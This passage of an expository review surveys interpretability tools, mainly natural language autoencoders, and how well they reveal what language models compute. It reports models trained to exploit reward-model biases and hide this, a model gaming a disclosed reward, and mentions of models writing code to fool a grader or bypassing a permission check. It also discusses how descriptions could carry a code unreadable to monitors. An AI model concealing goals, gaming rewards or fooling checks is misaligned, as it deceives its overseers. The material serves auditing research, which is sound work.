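where *h̄* is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if every estimate is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because it picks one word at a time and the reconstruction error can't be differentiated through those choices. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation. Each description receives the reward −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

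Nothing in this reward requires readable text. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garble while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this with a preliminary round of training, the *warm start*, and a penalty for drifting away from the style it produced. Reinforcement learning then maximises

E[ −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² ] − β KL(AV ‖ AV₀),

where AV₀ is the verbalizer just after the warm start. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the verbalizer's word probabilities have moved from those of AV₀, and β sets the size of the penalty.

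The two models could still have developed a private code that reads as fluent English. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

### Outside information in the warm start and the weights

An untrained copy of the explained model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, so training began with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets cut off at random points and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. The warm start alone gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of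 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude had the source text but not the activation. The prompt asked what the model "must be 'thinking about'", so Claude's lists are guesses about another model based on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The finished verbalizer receives only an activation, but it learned what a description should mention from Claude's guesses, and the penalty discourages it from moving far from them. The layout of Claude's lists was still visible at the end of training.

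The verbalizer's weights are the other source of outside information. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the explained model, so it has the same general knowledge. If an activation represents only a Korean royal dynasty, the verbalizer can add the name of a king to its description. Li and colleagues found the same problem with verbalizers that answer questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their verbalizer could infer things that go beyond the activation, and that there is no way to tell which part of an activation led to which statement.

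They also argue that an NLA has less opportunity to guess than an oracle. If an auditor asks an oracle whether a model took the user for a Russian speaker, the question suggests an answer. An NLA receives no question, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence.

### Themes, repetitions and edited descriptions

Such a case came up in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the other language well before the answer began, sometimes before anything in the prompt hinted at it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, which confirmed the suspicion independently of the descriptions.

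Individual statements are less reliable. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked claims from the Opus 4.6 descriptions against the source text, it judged 64% of those about the general theme correct, but only 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and repeated claims.

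They also tested whether the content of a description affects the model's behaviour. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 would complete the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

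*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(*z*_edited) − AR(*z*_original).

This worked about half the time. Some of the new endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The experiment is good evidence that the activation contained something related to the rhyme. But a push towards "mouse" might make the word more likely anywhere, even if the model had no plan. A second experiment avoids this problem because the edit did not contain the answer it produced. The system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and steering with the difference, made odd answers more common. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the setting through Anthropic's public interface.

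### Audits without the training data

The most demanding test was an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent had to discover the common cause of these behaviors. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement of the method for general readers, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

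The NLA's own training text did not include the invented study. But its verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held information about the study, and some descriptions mentioned Oxford by name. An auditor may not care whether the name came from the activation or the verbalizer, because either way it originated in the audited model's training. The source does matter for a claim about what the model was computing when it added the chocolate. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activations did contribute, since it fits earlier evidence that the later layers do not represent reward models.

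*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* provides a cleaner test. It applied the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models, unchanged, to 12 Taboo copies of those models, one for each combination of model and secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. On text that was identical for all three copies of a model and contained none of the three words, the descriptions included the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

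The verbalizers had no training on these copies, so the right word could not have come from their own knowledge either. This also means an auditor can examine a suspect model with a verbalizer made before the suspicious training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs lose little of their explained variance when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the original model.

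### How much of a description the text supports

A description can contain real information and still be largely invented. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the same four released NLAs. They used a language model to split each description into claims and compare them with the source text. Depending on the explained model, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted.

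One passage said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his surname as Gellell, then called him Tracy Ellzell. These names are all false, but the description still conveys that the text is revealing a person's real name, and two of the surnames resemble "Grizzell". A reconstructor could use such errors to get close to the right activation.

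Lek and colleagues also found that readers could learn a lot from the descriptions. A language model given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. It also answered questions about properties such as topic, tense and sentiment with 79% to 86% accuracy.

To follow these measures during training, they trained new NLAs on three open models by the same method. The descriptions became more specific and, for example, better distinguished "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book". But as reconstruction improved, the share of unsupported claims rose by up to 11 percentage points, and the number of writing defects also rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs. The studies used different models and judges, so it isn't clear whether larger models avoid the increase.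 Neither study found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate.

### Starting from false descriptions

If the reconstruction reward favoured true descriptions, training on it should correct a bad warm start. Two researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B in July 2026 by changing the text Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the mildest version, every description ended by calling for the destruction of Carthage, as the Roman senator Cato is said to have ended his speeches. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, about 12% of the training. A sentence that is the same for every activation does not help reconstruct any of them, and it uses up some of a limited number of tokens. Training with this reward can therefore remove outside information unrelated to the activation.

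In another version, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. When one text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. A language model later scored the accuracy of the trained NLAs' claims about new texts.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
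| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy of claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accuracy of claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false warm start almost matched the ordinary NLA on reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims were still false. Reinforcement learning made the ordinary NLA less accurate than it was after its warm start. Its final accuracy of 7.6% is close to Lek and colleagues' result for the released Qwen NLA, where the text supported about 7% of claims.

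One reason may be that a few true words provide most of the information needed for reconstruction. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the passage about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have been informative because they followed a pattern. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts, a reconstructor can learn to treat fishing villages as a sign of crafts.

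The experiment used one fairly small model and less training data than Anthropic used. The claims made by Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 were far more accurate, but its FVE was only 0.61. A high FVE is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, both within one model and between models.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld explain these results by dividing a description into a part that *identifies* the activation by when it occurs and a part that *characterises* it by what it does. For example, a description might say that an activation occurs on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor needs only enough information to find the right activation, and the identifying part may provide that.

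If someone replaces the second half of a description with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reward falls only if the new words move the reconstruction away from the original activation. A false statement that leaves the reconstruction unchanged earns the same reward as a true one. But people usually consult an NLA for the second half, because they want to know what the model was doing.

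Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern is expected if the reward depends on closeness to the activation, since true claims are on average the closest. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning.

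A proof in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* makes a related point. Let σ be any reversible change to the descriptions, such as swapping "dog" and "cat" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies σ and the reconstructor undoes it before reading, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV.

After the swap, every activation gets the same reconstruction, but a person who reads the descriptions will think that the dogs are cats. The proof shows that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule this out, so any guarantee about what the words mean has to come from something else. The warm start and the penalty make such a swap unlikely in practice, and the tests with paraphrases and translations showed little sign of one.

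The same paper measured how well descriptions identify a conversation and how well they settle what is true of it. A language model read the NLA's description of an activation from near the end of a conversation, then tried to pick out a true summary from a set of false ones. The score is the share of false summaries ranked below the true one, so guessing gives 50%. When the false summaries came from other conversations, the score was 86% for Qwen2.5-7B. When they were copies of the true summary with one or two facts changed, it was 61.5%. With the description of a different conversation, the reader still scored 56.3%, because the altered summaries can sometimes be spotted by their wording. The right description therefore closed only

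(61.5 − 56.3) / (100 − 56.3) = 12%

of the gap to a perfect score. For Gemma-3-12B the figure was 26%. A reader with the conversation itself closed more than 99% of the gap.

The distinction matters most for what Anthropic calls unverbalized evaluation awareness, in which a model suspects that it is being tested but does not say so. NLA descriptions indicated this suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test changed the rate in the expected direction, and making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower it. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But a state that represents artificial-sounding prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes, so the evidence does not establish that the model believes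 it is being tested.

They suggest building on the rabbit experiment by having an auditor edit only the part of a description that says what the activation does. If the reconstruction does not change, the reconstruction score is no evidence for that part. If it does change, the auditor could steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the description predicts.

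### Rewarding more than the average activation

Lek and colleagues identified another weakness in the reward, which affects even truthful descriptions. The reconstructor has to give a single answer. If several activations fit a description, its best guess points in the direction of their average μ(*z*), and the lowest expected error is

2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖.

Information that leaves the average unchanged therefore does not reduce the error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of right and left is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The lowest error is 2 with or without the description.

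Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation:

*x* = *ah* + *b*ε, with *a*² + *b*² = 1,

where ε is random noise. The reconstructor has to remove the noise, using the description as a guide. Suppose the true activation points right, *a* and *b* are equal, and the noisy copy happens to be (0.5, 0.5), halfway between right and up. Without a description, the best estimate is about (0.30, 0.30), and its squared error is 0.58. With "horizontal", up is no longer possible. The best estimate becomes (0.61, 0), and the error falls to 0.15. The description now earns a reward.

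Flow-NLA sums these gains over many noise levels. With almost no noise, the reconstructor doesn't need the description, and with almost nothing but noise, the task is the original one again, so most of the useful feedback comes from intermediate levels. Lek and colleagues kept the verbalizer's warm start and the penalty for drifting from it.

| Explained model | Training method | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description | Accuracy on questions about the text |
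|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Released NLA | 92.6% | 2.45 | 79.4% |
| | Retrained NLA | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Released NLA | 83.1% | 1.78 | 84.7% |
| | Retrained NLA | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Retrained NLA | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's rate of unsupported claims was 9 to 17 points lower than that of the retrained NLAs, though most of its claims were still unsupported. Its descriptions were about as useful for answering questions about the text, but slightly less useful for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification for two of the three models. The improvement came largely from avoiding the usual rise in unsupported claims, since the rate stayed near or below its level after the warm start. Factors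 other than the reward also matter, because the released and retrained NLAs for Qwen used the same type of reward and their rates differed by 9 points.

Flow-NLA still rewards a description for helping to recover an activation. It rewards more kinds of information, but it can also reward a false statement that narrows down the possibilities.

### Support in the text and faithfulness to the computation

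Lek and colleagues stress that their measure of unsupported claims concerns the source text, not the model's computation. At the end of the couplet's first line, for example, nothing in the text supports the statement that the next line will end with "rabbit", but the statement seems to have been true of the model. A description could also correctly report that the text mentions a carrot even if the carrot had no effect on what the model did next.

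The easiest way to write a fully supported description is to copy the text, which also helps with reconstruction because the activation came from that text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens instead of one. The longest verbatim quote in its descriptions averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the NLA with its full descriptions. An NLA could therefore score well on both support and reconstruction through text inversion, without describing anything the model had computed.

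More training does not reliably produce descriptions with the information an auditor wants. Bazzani and Mossing followed several NLAs for Qwen3-8B through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Results on every test improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to mention a suitable method for a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaces details that contribute little to reconstruction with details that contribute more.

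One way to reduce false claims is to reward claims that agree with the text. Lek and colleagues decided against this because it would bias descriptions away from what the activation alone can provide. Bazzani and Mossing tried it by having a language model read the text and several possible continuations, then score each description for accuracy. When they used these scores throughout training, the number of false claims fell, but mainly because the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language programme at Cornell, the ordinary NLA invented a student organisation at Berkeley, while the NLA trained for accuracy produced "Academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation".

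Using the scores only for a final 50 steps worked better. Accuracy rose substantially, vagueness increased only a little, and most other tests showed no clear decline. In the exception, the researchers added a concept to the model's activations while it read an unrelated text, and the descriptions were less likely to mention that concept after the extra training. A description that mentioned it would have been right about the activation but wrong about the text, and the accuracy reward penalises such statements.

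## Measuring what an explanation adds to the visible text

Someone who reads only an NLA's description of an activation can often answer questions about the text that produced the activation, but so can anyone who reads the text. People use interpretability tools to learn things about a model that the text does not reveal. To find out whether a tool provides such information, researchers have to compare a reader who has the tool's output with a reader who has everything except that output.

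### Predicting the model on new inputs

Leakage-adjusted simulatability only partly corrects for explanations that restate the model's output. In tests of *counterfactual simulatability*, the reader instead predicts the model's output on changed inputs. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant earns less than £20,000. A reader can predict that the model would approve the same application with an income of £30,000. The reader could not predict this from an explanation that only repeated the refusal.

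The usual score is the gain in accuracy over a reader without the explanation. If one reader correctly predicts 85% of a model's decisions with an explanation, and another predicts 84% from the application forms and a few past decisions alone, the explanation has added one percentage point.

The second reader should have everything the first has except what came from the model's internals. Both should have the input, examples of the model's behaviour, the model's own answers to questions, and any outside information the explainer used. If the explainer read a doctor's report and the second reader did not, the measured gain will include whatever the report reveals.

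### An upper limit on the gain

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this problem the *elicitation confounder*. Suppose an auditor examines a model's activations and works out that it recommends only cars built before 2010. If the model would have stated this rule when asked, the auditor's success is no evidence that the activations were needed.

They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. It involves five quantities:

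- *D* is the record of the model's inputs and outputs that the predictor has seen.
- *V* is the explanation that the model gives of itself when asked.
- *W* is the tool's output.
- *X* is a new input.
- *Y* is the model's output on *X*, either 0 or 1.

Write Acc\*(*D*, *V*) for the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach from *D*, *V* and *X*, and Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) for the highest accuracy with the tool's output as well. Then

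0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) ).

The conditional mutual information *I* is the information *W* provides about *Y* beyond *D*, *V* and *X*. It is measured here in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If the tool provides 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √(½ × 0.02) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what is already in *D*, *V* and *X*, the gain is zero.

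The proof considers the best predictor, which always picks the likelier output. If output 1 has probability η, this predictor is right with probability ½ + |η − ½|. Learning *W* changes η, and accuracy can rise by no more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits the size of the change to the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. The average of that divergence is the mutual information.

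The actual gain in accuracy can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose a predictor assigns an output a 70% chance, and the tool's result changes this to 60% or 80%, equally often. The result provides about 0.024 nats of information, so the formula gives a limit of 11 percentage points. But the predictor's accuracy does not change, because it picks the same output either way.

The limit also applies only to an ideal predictor, which knows every general pattern in the data and ignores whatever doesn't help. A real predictor can do worse with a tool than without it. It can also improve because the tool's output contains a hint about the task, even if the hint includes nothing specific to the explained model.

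### Planted rules in Pando

Zhong and colleagues built Pando to separate what interpretability tools add from what a model reveals about itself. They fine-tuned 720 copies of the language model Gemma-2-2B to follow hidden rules, so they knew the correct explanation of every decision. In one of the three tasks, the model reads a description of a car and recommends whether to buy it. Each description gives ten facts, including the brand, year, price and number of seats, and the hidden rule depends on one to four of them. A simple rule might be "yes if the car was built in 2010 or earlier". The rules are random, so knowing which cars are worth buying doesn't help a predictor.

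A third of the models learned to give only the decision. Another third learned to add a faithful reason, and the rest learned to add a misleading reason based on facts their rule did not use. To get a reason from a model, the researchers started its reply with the model's decision and the word "because", and let the model continue.

To predict a model's decisions about cars, GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule that seemed to explain ten of them, and GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 other cars. In some versions, GPT-5.1 also received the model's reasons or a tool's output for the ten cars. Two of the tools use gradients. One measures how strongly each fact affects the decision score, and the other, *relevance patching* (RelP), traces the score back through the network using modified rules. The *logit lens* converts the activations at each layer into the words they would favour if that layer were the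 last. Zhong and colleagues report the car results separately in an online version of their paper.

| Added to the ten decisions | No reasons taught | Faithful reasons | Misleading reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.4% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| The model's own reasons | 75.8% | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| Gradient | 76.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% |
| RelP | 80.7% | 77.6% | 77.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 75.2% | 70.6% | 74.3% |
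| Logit lens | 74.2% | 71.8% | 74.3% |

When the model gave faithful reasons, they helped more than any tool. RelP added six points over the ten decisions alone, but an auditor who made only that comparison would have missed that asking the model for its reasons added nine.

When the reasons were absent or misleading, the gradient methods gained about 3 to 5 points on average across the three tasks, while the other tools stayed close to the baseline or fell slightly below it. In the car task, the gradient methods gained 2.4 to 6.3 points. With 80 models per column, each score in this task has a margin of error of about four points, so the smaller differences between tools mean little.

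Part of the gradient methods' gain over the language-model baseline could have come without access to the model. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that uses only rules of the type they had planted and takes a majority vote among those that fit the ten decisions. Across the three tasks, without taught reasons, the program scored 77.1%, against 75.0% for the baseline, 77.9% for the gradient and 79.7% for RelP. Its two-point lead over the baseline came from outside information about the form of the rules.

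The gradient methods have a clearer lead in finding which facts a rule depends on. On a score from 0 to 100 that rewards naming those facts and no others, RelP reached 78.4, the gradient 73.6, the voting program 68.0 and the baseline 61.6. Much of this lead disappears when the methods are scored on prediction accuracy, because predicting a decision that depends on price also requires finding the price at which the decision changes.

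Zhong and colleagues also examined why most tools added so little. They measured what explained the variation in each tool's importance scores for the five facts with two possible values, such as the brand or the interior. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% in the logit lens's. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. Its scores therefore mostly showed that the description mentioned something like a brand, which any reader could see.

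The logit lens may have done poorly in Pando partly because training had damaged the models. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that Pando's decision-only car models had lost some general abilities, such as holding an ordinary conversation. They retrained 80 of these models on the same rules with a method that does less damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most. Four measures of recovery explained a quarter of the variation in how much its accuracy changed, but little of the variation for most other tools.

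Wang and colleagues also repeated the procedure on a single model with RelP and got five different rules, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. Testing a tool on one or two models would therefore provide almost no evidence of how well it works.

### Measuring the causes of natural behaviour

Pando's rules are artificial, and a tool could work better or worse on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore built CHIVE, an automated procedure that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and measures what causes it. It has four steps:

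1. The explained model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour. It writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether an answer shows the behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to test possible causes. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate language model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
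4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", only one of 30 answers had such a mistake, so Gemma had apparently relied more on the misleading names than on the arithmetic.

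Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The dataset counts a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leaves out the cases in between. The false claims are plausible, because the agent thought those edits were worth testing. The labels come from the measured frequencies, so errors in the agent's written explanation do not affect them.

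A predictor received the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five requests to a tool that reads the explained model's activations. The tools were an activation oracle, an NLA and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The predictors could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

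The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor receives | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Without the first row, an AUC of 0.81 would have looked like good evidence for the activation oracle. The result was the same for a second explained model, Qwen3-8B, whether or not it reasoned in writing before answering. Changing the number of requests or tokens per request made no significant difference. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

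### Why the tools did not help

The tools did affect the predictors' answers. Opus changed its yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of the claims, depending on the tool, but corrections and new errors roughly cancelled out. More than four fifths of the changes caused by the NLA were to "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy therefore rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

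Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but almost never connected the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, the NLA descriptions that the predictor requested stated the causal link for only three. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they mostly repeated what the predictor could infer from the conversation. Adding these hints to the predictor's estimate raised the AUC by 0.001.

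In one failure, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video platform Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc". The NLA descriptions at that point were about naming famous streamers. xQc is one, which made the descriptions plausible, and the predictor attributed Gemma's choice to his fame. But "xqc" also appeared in the prompt as the default value for an unrelated tool, and when the agent changed that value, Gemma stopped choosing xQc. The predictor without the NLA had identified the default value and got the claim right.

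In another case the NLA helped. Gemma had explained a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it, but the code was a by-product of software that reconstructs source code from a compiled program. The predictor first attributed the mistake to the surrounding code and gave a 25% chance that Gemma would repeat it without that code. The NLA's descriptions mentioned only compiler optimisation at every token of the explanation, which suggested a memorised association. The predictor then raised its estimate to 72%, and Gemma did repeat the mistake.

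The same kinds of tools have succeeded on models that researchers fine-tuned to hide something. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the cause of the model's behavior is in the prompt. A Taboo model that hides the word "moon" has activations related to the moon even when the prompt does not mention it, so an auditor can look for concepts that are out of place. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, so a tool that reports it gives the predictor no new information.

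### Reasons not to dismiss the tools

In a blog post with the same title, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) warn against concluding that the tools are useless. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Anthropic, where most of the team works, uses these tools in its published reports on new models to study more elaborate behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. Models may represent such behaviour more clearly than simple behaviour. Those reports also tend to focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, which could be more informative than the average output in CHIVE. They often examine what a model believed, for example whether it knew it was concealing something, which may be worth knowing even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit.

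They add that such statements often imply a prediction anyway. For example, learning that a model considered its bypass of a permission check legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it considered doing so illegitimate. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them experimentally. They also note that most case studies in Anthropic's reports lack a comparison with someone who only read the conversation.

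Some researchers value the tools mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with four cases from the paper that introduced NLAs, including Russian answers to English prompts and Claude's planning of the word "rabbit" as a rhyme. They described each behaviour to two Claude models that predated the paper and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The comparison is not quite fair to the NLA, because someone had to notice and describe the behaviour first. A tool may still be useful to an auditor who scans thousands of conversations for anything suspicious, even if a good guesser could have explained each case afterwards.

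CHIVE is also limited in what it can show. Nobody knows how well a perfect reader of activations would do, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the experiment. A tool's output could also be entirely faithful but add nothing because the conversation already made the cause obvious.

### Testing what models say about themselves

A model can also explain its own answers. Atanasova and colleagues designed their 2023 word-insertion test for this case. A trained editor and a random word generator each try inserting words at four places in the input, and an explanation fails if it leaves out inserted words that changed the answer.

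The share of unfaithful explanations that the test finds depends on how often the inserted words change the answer. In the worst result, on common-sense questions, the answer changed for 67.5% of the inputs, and the new explanation left out the inserted words in 87.5% of those cases, for an overall rate of 59%. In the worst set-ups on the other two datasets, the overall rates were 37% and 52%. A weaker editor would have found fewer words that changed the answer and made the same model look more faithful.

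Atanasova and colleagues do not treat these figures as estimates of overall unfaithfulness. They acknowledge that an inserted word might change the answer by shifting the model's attention to other words, in which case an explanation that leaves it out may not be mistaken. The test can also miss unfaithful explanations. An explanation that repeated the whole input would always pass, and so would one that mentioned the inserted word but gave it the wrong role.

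Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that random insertions often produce unnatural or irrelevant text. Their own test uses real records, such as those of heart patients or bank customers. A model makes a yes-or-no judgment about one record and explains it. A predictor sees the record and the judgment, then predicts the model's judgment on a similar record that differs in at most two features. It does this once with the explanation and once without. The researchers also report the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

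normalised gain = (Acc_with − Acc_without) / (1 − Acc_without).

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 6 of 20 possible errors, so the normalised gain is 30%.

Researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of records, with five other language models as predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. But for about 5% to 15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved into the men when the two groups changed places.

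The most informative comparison replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had made the same judgment but had no access to the first model's internals.

| Explained models | Normalised gain, own explanations | Normalised gain, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
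| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The borrowed explanations produced 88% to 95% of the gain, so an outsider who saw only the record and the judgment could supply most of what the predictors learned. Mayne and colleagues emphasise the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points, which they attribute to the models' privileged knowledge of themselves. This difference is statistically reliable, but it probably corresponds to only about one point of ordinary accuracy.

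CHIVE's results are less favourable. Untrained models' explanations of their own odd behaviour did not help predictors. Training the models on CHIVE's findings made their explanations helpful to weak predictors but misleading to strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on the same facts about Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, so there was no sign that Qwen had privileged knowledge of itself.

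The type of task may account for much of the disagreement. When a model judges the risk of heart disease, it probably uses roughly the same reasons as other models and doctors, and can state them. It is less likely to be able to explain why it miscalculated the range of a function. The predictors also differed, and a stronger predictor gains less from being told something it could already infer.

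### When the model is usually right

The success of borrowed explanations points to a general weakness of simulatability. People can often predict a good model's answer by working out the correct one, so an explanation can help them just by giving them facts about the world.

Suppose the pneumonia classifier that relied on a hospital's tag gives the correct diagnosis for 90% of X-rays. An explainer with access to a radiologist's report outputs the explanation that the classifier detects fluid in the lungs. A reader who did not know that fluid indicates pneumonia now diagnoses every new X-ray correctly, and so predicts the classifier's diagnosis 90% of the time. If the reader predicted it 70% of the time before, the measure credits the false explanation with a gain of 20 percentage points. A reader who learned about the tag instead could also predict the classifier's mistakes.

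Researchers can easily tell the two explanations apart by reporting results separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs. The reader who looks for fluid would be right about every correct diagnosis and wrong about every mistake. Comparing the explanation with one written for a different model, as Mayne and colleagues did, also helps. As in tests that randomise a model's weights, any gain that remains after the substitution cannot depend on what this particular model computed.

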